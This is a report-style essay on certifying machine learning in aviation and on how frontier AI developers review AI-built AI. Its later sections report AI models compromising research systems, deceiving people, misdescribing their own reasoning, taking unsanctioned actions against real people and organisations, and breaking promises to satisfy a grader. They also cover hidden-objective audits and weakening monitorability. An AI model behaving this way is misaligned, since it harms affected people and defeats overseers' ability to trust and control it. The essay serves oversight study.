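NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, while Proposed Issue 3 also explores Level 3.

### From operating domain to data

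A developer has to define the *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the Level C sign detector, Dmitriev and colleagues required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day. They also specified three ranges each for the camera's distance from the sign, its height and its sideways offset. The number of combinations is

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

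Each image can show only one combination, so a set of 500 can't include every combination. Some gaps, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter, but others, such as fog at dusk in Boston, might.

The data also have to match the system's requirements. The original requirement was to recognise signs within 75 metres, but the data requirements for the Level C version covered distances of only 10 to 16 metres. This does little harm in a demonstration, and the researchers had chosen the original figures arbitrarily. In a real project it would be a serious gap, which a reviewer with no knowledge of neural networks could find by comparing the two sets of requirements.

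According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA gives only limited guidance on how to carry assumptions about a system's use through to the evidence about its training.

EASA also expects developers to show that their data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the operating domain. Developers must record every step from the raw data to the final model so that others can work out how they produced a particular version.

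### Learning assurance

*Learning assurance* is EASA's term for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust. Checks on data, training and the trained model replace some of the older checks on requirements and code.

A model *generalises* if it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. Under Issue 2, developers have to quantify how far performance might fall on such examples. Suppose a network misreads two of 200 independent test images, an error rate of 1%. The binomial formula that banks can use for exceedances gives testers 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3.1%. The test therefore supports a requirement of 95% accuracy, but not 99%.

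The calculation also assumes that the images the network will process in service resemble the test images. If the test images came from a simulator that draws fog badly, a good score is little evidence that the network will work in real fog. Developers therefore need a large test set and good reasons to think it is realistic.

*Robustness* is the ability to cope with small disturbances and abnormal conditions, such as a raindrop on the lens. Dmitriev and colleagues tested the pilot's aid on dark images, images with poor visibility, and objects that carried text but were not signs. In poor visibility, they accepted either a correct detection or no detection. Accepting a missed detection is reasonable for a pilot's aid but might not be for a system that decides when to brake.

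### Explanations for different people

EASA distinguishes between explanations for the engineers and auditors who examine a system and explanations for the people who use it. For a system that detects airport signs, an engineer might use a *heatmap*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. If it highlights the grass behind a sign, the engineer has good reason to look for a flaw in the training data. A pilot taxiing towards a junction needs to know, early enough to act, which sign the system has detected and how far to rely on that detection, and can't do much with a heatmap. EASA therefore wants the amount of detail to fit the situation.

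When developers can't fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects them to add safety measures that reduce the remaining risk, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions, and it rejects the idea that labeling a system "AI" justifies understanding it less.

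The pilots have a point about consistency, because aviation authorities have not normally excused developers of critical software from having to explain it. But applying that standard strictly to a neural network's weights would rule out nearly every useful network, even one that only reads signs aloud.

### The joint standard and the FAA

Detailed methods usually come from an industry standard, such as DO-178C. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been preparing one for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August of that year, gave June 2026 as the target and mentioned about 1,800 comments still being addressed. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, now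 due on December 31.

The first edition will cover only *supervised* learning, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers. It excludes any component that keeps learning in service. It will apply only up to Level C, so developers can't use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at Level A or B. The committee plans to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second edition.

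Stopping at Level C makes some statistical sense. By the rule of thumb for failure-free testing, about 300,000 hours without a failure would support Level C's target of one failure in 100,000 hours, while Level A's target would require three billion hours. Developers could plausibly reach 300,000 hours with simulators, though the results would be only as reliable as the simulator.

EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the finished model. FAA staff have told companies to expect requirements for measured properties, such as a model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This demand is reasonable because, while decades of accident reports suggest that careful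 teams write avionics code with few errors, nobody has a comparable record for training neural networks.

The FAA has no separate regulations for machine learning. It expects its existing regulations, which require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to limit the harm from failures, to be adequate for networks that no longer change. It agrees on new kinds of evidence project by project, in documents called issue papers, as it did with Collins. In 2024, the FAA planned to follow these with general position papers in early 2026 and eventually an advisory circular, the kind of document that recognises DO-178C. It appears not to have issued an advisory circular on machine learning by early December 2026.

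The FAA calls a fixed network "learned AI" and one that keeps changing in service "learning AI". A manufacturer may use flight data to retrain a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. A learning system changes while in use, so nobody can examine each version. In 2024 the FAA expected research on this problem to take more than three years, and it thinks such systems may need new rules, such as repeated certification.

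EASA's early approvals are also limited to systems that finish learning beforehand. Proposed Issue 3 addresses reinforcement learning, but a developer can train a system by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze the weights before flight.

### Bounding a network with a simple monitor

If nobody can explain a component, developers can still restrict what it does. They can pair it with a monitor of the kind Rushby recommended, a small conventional program that blocks any output that breaks a simple rule. The Level C sign detector has one. Each network draws a box around the sign and names its type. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both name the same type and the boxes overlap enough:

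overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The researchers set the minimum overlap at 0.32. Suppose each network draws a box 40 pixels wide and 15 high, with one box 20 pixels to the right of the other. Each box covers 600 pixels, they share 300, and together they cover 900. The overlap is 300/900, or about 0.33, so the monitor passes the answer. If the shift were 21 pixels, the overlap would be 285/915, or about 0.31, and the monitor would block the answer.

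Engineers can certify this monitor in the usual way, without knowing how either network works. Its rule has two conditions, so three tests are enough for MC/DC.

The monitor offers only limited protection, however. The researchers chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to catch a particular share of errors, and the example shows that boxes half a sign apart can pass. The monitor also never examines the sign itself, so if both networks miss a sign, there is no disagreement to detect. The original detector distinguished only two types of sign, so if both networks got the type wrong, they would give the same wrong answer. The researchers used different network designs, programmers and simulators to make shared mistakes less likely, but both simulators might make signs look cleaner than real ones.

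A monitor also needs a safe backup to switch to. The FAA wants researchers to explain why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system. Usually it's because the backup is less useful. Braking, for example, is often safe on a taxiway but doesn't get the aircraft to the gate. In the air there may be no equivalent of braking, so the backup has to fly the aircraft well enough by itself.

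Dmitriev and colleagues also used the monitor to justify developing each network to Level D inside a Level C system. It is unclear whether regulators would accept this. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't lower a network's level just because it is part of a larger system, and that the FAA didn't do so for Collins. A monitor may therefore make a system safer without making the network much easier to certify.

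### What takes the place of an explanation

Dmitriev and colleagues compared DO-178C's Level C objectives with the guidance EASA had published by 2023. They found no equivalent in the guidance for tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests or measuring statement coverage. The new traceability applies to data instead. The researchers tagged each image with the requirements it served, so a reviewer could find all the images of fog and notice if there were too few. Requirements can't be traced beyond the training data to individual weights, because each image affects many weights and no weight corresponds only to fog.

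The difference would matter most after an accident. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could find the rule that moved the stabiliser, learn why Boeing had changed it and see that it relied on a single sensor. If a neural network contributed to a crash, investigators could reconstruct its data, training and test results, and perhaps reproduce the mistake. The developer could then retrain the network with similar images added. But retraining can change weights throughout the network, so it might cause mistakes in conditions the network had handled correctly before, and the developer could find them only through further testing.

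## How AI developers review systems that AI helped to build

AI companies now leave much of the work of training and testing neural networks to AI agents. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI shelved a model in September because of its own safety tests, and an outside group spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But neither the leading developers' safety frameworks nor the main laws on frontier AI appear to require anyone to understand AI-written work before a company relies on it.

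### How much of the work AI does

The 46% comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026). The estimates for longer tasks were lower but had also risen sharply since March.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that required watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that required writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

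This makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose those were the only two kinds of task, and agents never got better at either. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 50% in October, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 52%:

0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%

0.5 × 79% + 0.5 × 25% = 52%

OpenAI acknowledges this problem. It also relied on AI to grade the work, at least in the first version of these figures. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September 6 with the same main title, explains that an AI agent classified the outcomes and that the results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. In the September data, people had intervened in the agents' work at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

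Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models lead, weighted by human working time. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, the level at which people can approve work without understanding it. The 26% figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

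Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a comparable measure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it, but that figure covers all of Google's software. A narrower example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

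OpenAI's researchers still make the large decisions, including what to prioritize, which results to pursue and whether to release a model. But this may be changing too. Researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about the first stage of training.

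### What people still understand

The volume of the agents' work alone makes it hard to follow. In October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per OpenAI researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent half of an eight-hour day reviewing this would have about five minutes for each hour of agent activity. Agents probably spend some of those hours waiting for programs to finish, but nobody could read everything they do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

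Some habits that spread knowledge between people are also disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This surely saves time, but the experts may no longer hear which parts of their system keep going wrong.

The most direct experiment on understanding is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by Shen and Tamkin (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had used. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough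 to be due to chance.

Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write everything. Participants chose their own approach, so this may only show that curious people learn more. The assistant was a chatbot, and agents that write whole programs could plausibly have a larger effect because they leave people even less to do.

A second experiment is more encouraging. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without. Different developers then extended the resulting code without AI help. Overall, AI help with the original code made no significant difference to the second group's speed or the quality of their work.

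These results are compatible, because AI-assisted code can be readable even if the person who nominally produced it learned less in the process. A company could therefore recover some of the lost understanding by having somebody study the code carefully, as the Darlington inspectors did. But neither experiment involved researchers at an AI company or the very large codebases they work on, so the results are only a rough guide to how well those researchers understand their code.

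### What interpretability can explain

Reading the code would not explain the learned weights. Interpretability researchers can now trace parts of a model's internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One group of internal signals approximated the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

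The model gave the correct answer but described its own method incorrectly. This matters for AI-built AI because the easiest way to get an explanation of a new system is to ask that system or the AI that built it. Clarity and confidence are not good evidence that either system's explanation is true.

The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a prompt a few dozen words long could take hours of human effort. Even when the method worked, it explained one response rather than the model's behaviour in general.

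Interpretability works better when researchers have something specific to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams combined interpretability with searches of the training data, so access to the weights doesn't fully explain their success. They also knew there was something to find, which reviewers of an ordinary model do not.

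Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was shifting from trying to explain networks completely to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

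Lindsey's observation is a good reason to want explanations, because a model that has learned to be honest in one kind of test may not be honest elsewhere. If researchers could see why the model's behaviour had changed, they could predict how far the change would extend to other situations. At present they can sometimes do this for a single behaviour, but not for a whole model.

### Thresholds for automated research

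The developers' safety frameworks are voluntary policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework each have two thresholds for AI research.

| Developer | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
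| OpenAI | Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind | Automation: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and a review of the safety case |

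A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale use inside the company, which is sensible because a model that automates research can do harm before its release.

OpenAI's lower threshold is rather vague. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition alone does not make clear how far such an intern falls short of a capable mid-career engineer.

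Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes risk reports every few months, in which it must argue that the risks from its models are acceptable. The policy calls for outside review in some circumstances. It also has an early warning threshold for automated research, based on whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.

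METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

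### How hard it is to measure the pace

The dispute over a few hundredths seems odd given how uncertain these estimates are. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, explains why more code need not mean equally faster research. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then goes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

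times faster. Experts disagree widely about how to make this conversion. Anthropic once estimated that overall progress would double only if AI raised its staff's productivity about ten times more than it already had, which would mean a gain of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary speed-up at around five times. If Redwood is right, a company could pass the threshold while its own calculations showed it to be a long way off.

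Surveys of employees don't settle the question either. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had surveyed too few people and asked questions that were too coarse. METR's own randomised experiment in 2025 had shown that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower across 246 tasks, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the agents help.

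METR therefore looked at results, in this case Anthropic's benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

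Even a perfect measurement of speed would not show how much people understand. A company could double its pace while its researchers followed every step, or progress slowly with agents whose work nobody read. The thresholds measure how much AI contributes, and the precautions they trigger mostly concern security and safe behaviour. Writing a safety case or risk report requires more understanding than reporting a test score, because somebody has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. But none of the three frameworks appears to require the people who approve a model to show that they understand how AI agents built it.

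### What outside reviewers can see

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. As with effective challenge at a bank, how well this review works depends heavily on whether the reviewers can disagree with people who want to release a model without being penalized for it.

Outside reviewers have less to lose by disagreeing. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that Claude was very unlikely to sabotage anything important. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft for that review. METR (2026) then gave detailed feedback on a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6, covering its February 11 and March 3 versions.

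METR's most thorough effort ran from mid-August to late October, when it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The public learned much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions. But other experts can't check how METR reached its conclusions, so they have to trust its judgement.

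METR also worked at Anthropic by invitation and could not delay a release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. This would make it harder for one friendly reviewer to become the only source of outside opinion. Anthropic would still choose the evaluators, unless a law or a regulator did.

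Outside criticism can still lead to changes. In October 2026, METR reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### When safety concerns stopped work

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that internal safety tests can influence a release. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

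This was a considerable improvement on JPMorgan's review, in which the reviewers found a serious weakness and let the bank use the model anyway. But the decision was based on how the AI model behaved. A developer can keep training a model that fails until it passes, without finding out why it deceived anyone. If Lindsey is right that such training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts, there is some reason to doubt a pass on the second attempt.

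OpenAI had already interrupted its research that summer. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. On August 7, it restricted Astra further because of early evidence about the model's hacking abilities.

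In the week after that restriction, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A review can therefore stop work on one model while research overall continues at almost the same rate. That is adequate if the danger lies in one model, but not if AI is producing research faster than people can follow it.

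### What the law requires

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Some mandatory rules already exist, although they mostly require disclosure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This duty is particularly relevant to automated research, most of which happens before any release.

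New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small for companies of that size.

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will begin in 2028. If auditors only have to check whether a company followed its own framework, they could approve a model that nobody at the company understands, because the framework might not require anyone to understand it.

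The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The postponement of the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems does not affect these duties.

The EU AI Act also requires technical documentation that covers a model's key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". This comes closest to what US bank supervisors asked for in 2011. The documentation must give a reason even for a design choice that an agent made. But the agent can write that reason too, and the Act doesn't require any employee to show that they understand it or that it is true.

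## Which mechanisms carry over to AI-built AI, and where the comparison fails

If an AI agent writes the reasons for its own design choices, someone has to check whether they are true. Banks, aviation authorities and a nuclear regulator have all had to check explanations from people who wanted approval, and most of their methods could work in some form for AI-built AI. These methods work best on the code, data and decisions that surround the learned weights, badly on the weights themselves, and worst on a system that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

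| Case | What had to be understood | By whom | On what evidence | Who could refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2011 | A model's purpose, workings and limits | Independent validators | Design review, monitoring, comparison with results | The bank | Banks relied on it heavily; critics complained of routine paperwork |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | A new risk model | The bank's own review group | Methodology and limited back-testing | The review group | Approval with a condition that nobody enforced; $6.2 billion lost on the portfolio |
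| US bank guidance, 2026 | Mostly purpose and limits | Reviewers with "sufficient independence" | Largely the bank's choice | The bank | Generative and agentic AI left out; too early to judge the rest |
| Avionics code | Why each line exists | Developers and independent checkers | Traced requirements, tests, coverage | The aviation authority | Few coding errors in accidents; unsafe requirements in the 737 MAX |
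| Code-writing tools | The output, or the tool's translation rules | The developer | Full checks or tool qualification | The aviation authority | Most compilers go unqualified because developers test the compiled program |
| Darlington | What the shutdown programs did | Three teams and the regulator's reviewer | Tables worked out from the code | The regulator | A delayed licence, then a redesign |
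| Machine learning in aircraft | Data, training and performance | The developer and the authority | Learning assurance | The aviation authority | Rules unfinished in early December 2026 |
| AI developers' reviews | Capabilities and risks | Staff and invited outsiders | Tests and risk reports | The company's leaders | OpenAI shelved a model; its research continued |

Refusal had the most effect at Darlington, where an outside regulator could keep the station shut and the software was small enough to inspect in full. AI developers, by contrast, generally don't need an outside body's approval before they use their models, and the models are too large for anyone to inspect line by line.

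### The case for borrowing from banks and aircraft

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents bank model risk management as a general discipline that applies wherever an institution delegates important decisions to models and bears the losses from their errors. A frontier AI developer fits only the first half of that description. A badly behaved model would hurt the company, but in a catastrophe most of the losses would fall on other people, so the company has less reason than a bank to pay for careful review.

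*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for very complex systems. The paper adds that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That is true only in the narrow sense that the 737 MAX's software did what its requirements specified. Nobody verifies the billion-hour figure by measurement. Aviation usefully shows that a regulator can set a numerical target and require extensive work towards it, but not that anyone can measure whether the target has been met.

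*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends aviation's documentation and third-party validation as a model for AI, but notes that AI systems, unlike aviation systems, may gain capabilities nobody foresaw and may be dangerous during development. An unfinished autopilot on a laboratory bench can't crash an aircraft, whereas OpenAI's agents have compromised the company's own research systems. A review just before public release may therefore come too late.

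Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, thinks aviation's rules fail for AI models but suit the documents that tell a model what to do. He blames the failure on randomness, since a language model can answer the same question in different ways. Randomness is only part of the reason, because engineers can make a network give identical answers every time and still be unable to trace a weight to a requirement.

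Zietsman's most useful suggestion comes from the rules for qualifying tools. Under those rules, a qualification lapses when the tool or its environment changes, unless the developer shows that the change doesn't matter. He examined 34 files of instructions for AI systems and found that none stated when it would stop being valid. He designed the scoring scheme himself and AI models did the scoring, but a reader can easily check whether a file has an expiry condition.

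### Independent challenge with the power to stop

For AI-built AI, independent challenge would mean review by a group outside the team that wants the successor. The company would need the group's approval before the successor did any research, and the older system would stay in use until the group confirmed that the team had met every condition. In practice, JPMorgan's reviewers lacked the power to keep an older model in use until that point.

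Most people who know enough to challenge a frontier model work for the companies that build such models, or may want to later. A regulator that hired from this group would get reviewers with friends at the company, and it would probably get weaker reviewers if it hired from outside. The Canadian regulator had a similar problem in 1987 and dealt with it by hiring Parnas. It didn't have to prove that the Darlington software was wrong, because it could refuse software that nobody could review. A legislature can quickly give a regulator the power to refuse, but expertise takes much longer to build, so the regulator would have to borrow it at first, perhaps from groups such as METR.

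### Documentation that a stranger can test

Developers could record the reasons for each important design choice, the alternatives they rejected and the experiments that failed. To test the record, an auditor could give it to a competent researcher from outside the project and ask them to predict, without AI help, experimental results that the auditor has withheld. If the researcher had to say which of two versions did better in each of 20 experiments, guessing would give about ten right answers, and would give 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

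An AI system can produce a long, well-organised record in minutes, and the record may be wrong in a way that helps the system continue its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a similar problem after a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked the model whether the project's maintainer was a real person. It often argued that he was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that would have let the model continue its task.

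The prediction test gives some protection against this, because even a well-written false explanation should lead to bad predictions. The test works only where there are experimental results to predict, so it doesn't cover questions such as why the company wanted the system.

### Tracing each change to a purpose

Every change to a successor's code, data or training would need a written purpose and a named person who approved it. An ordinary program could also list all the differences between the old training process and the new one, and someone would have to match each difference to an approved change. This would help reviewers catch something an agent had added without being asked.

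AI research has loose purposes, though. Almost any change can be traced to a purpose like "better reasoning". A stricter rule would require a prediction, such as that the change will raise the score on a certain test by two points without changing the rate of dishonest answers. Everyone could then see whether the team was wrong. Even a precise purpose can be dangerous, as Boeing's was when it extended MCAS.

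### Checking the output or qualifying the builder

In aviation, developers can either check a tool's output or qualify the tool. This approach works for the code and formal proofs that an AI agent produces, because people can check them. Neither option is available for learned weights, because nobody can check them completely and an agent that designs a training run has no translation rules to qualify.

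Developers can still separate the parts of the system. They could fully check the code and the programs that filter data and grade answers, then treat the weights as an unchecked component and restrict what it may do. They could also adapt Wheeler's answer to Thompson's corrupted compiler by having another company's model filter a sample of the same training data. The two selections wouldn't match exactly, but a person could read the cases where they differ, which is far less work than reading all the data.

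### Keeping safety functions small

A reactor's shutdown computers could be simple because they monitored only a few measurements, but no similar measurement detects sabotage by an AI. A small program can't tell good research code from code with a subtle, deliberate flaw, so developers use other language models as monitors, and people can't explain those models either. In aviation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of methods for certifying machine learning, which found that no single method was sufficient at every level of criticality.

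However, a small program can limit what an agent has access to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. If AISI had blocked the network, the model's reasoning about which people and organisations were real would not have mattered. The equivalent inside an AI company would be a short program that people write and understand, and that agents cannot edit. It would control the agents' network access, computing budget and permission to change training code.

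These barriers are becoming more important. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2, 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Banks compare a model's estimates with actual outcomes, and *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) adapts this practice to language models. The adapted version includes robustness tests and a search for patterns in the model's errors, particularly under stress. Reviewers of AI-built AI could also forecast how the successor will behave and compare those forecasts with records from its first months in use.

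Suppose reviewers list 40 kinds of misbehaviour and give each a 10% chance of appearing within three months, so they expect to see about four. If 12 appear, the reviewers probably understand the system less well than they thought, even if none of the 12 did any harm. The method is of little use for judging events that have never happened, but a team that is often surprised by small failures should not be confident about large ones.

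### Scaling the work to the consequences

Developers could not give every change a Darlington-style inspection, so they would have to decide how much review each change needs by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. For example, a change to how the successor is rewarded needs far more review than a new label on a chart.

People have to choose the grade before they know what the successor can do, so they may set it too low. Boeing's engineers made a similar mistake when they rated a failure of MCAS as "major" because they expected pilots to correct it. Small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them getting a high grade. Developers could reduce both problems by starting with a high grade and lowering it only when evidence supports it, and by grading the total difference between the successor and the last system that had a full review.

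### An agent proposes a change to its successor's training

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes to train its successor on 40,000 new programming tasks. An automatic *grader*, a program that scores each answer by running tests on it, would replace human graders for about half of the training. In a small trial, the successor solved 67% of a separate set of tasks, up from 61%.

A reviewer can trace a lot of this. The stated purpose is to give the successor more practice than people have time to grade. The grader is ordinary code, and a reviewer who reads it might notice that it counts the tests an answer passes but doesn't check whether the successor has edited the tests. The reviewer can also read some of the tasks, but even if 300 chosen at random have no faults, about 1% of the whole set, or 400 tasks, could still reward the wrong thing.

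Reading cannot reveal whether the successor learns to write good programs or to please the grader, because the two look identical whenever the grader rewards good programs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

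| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

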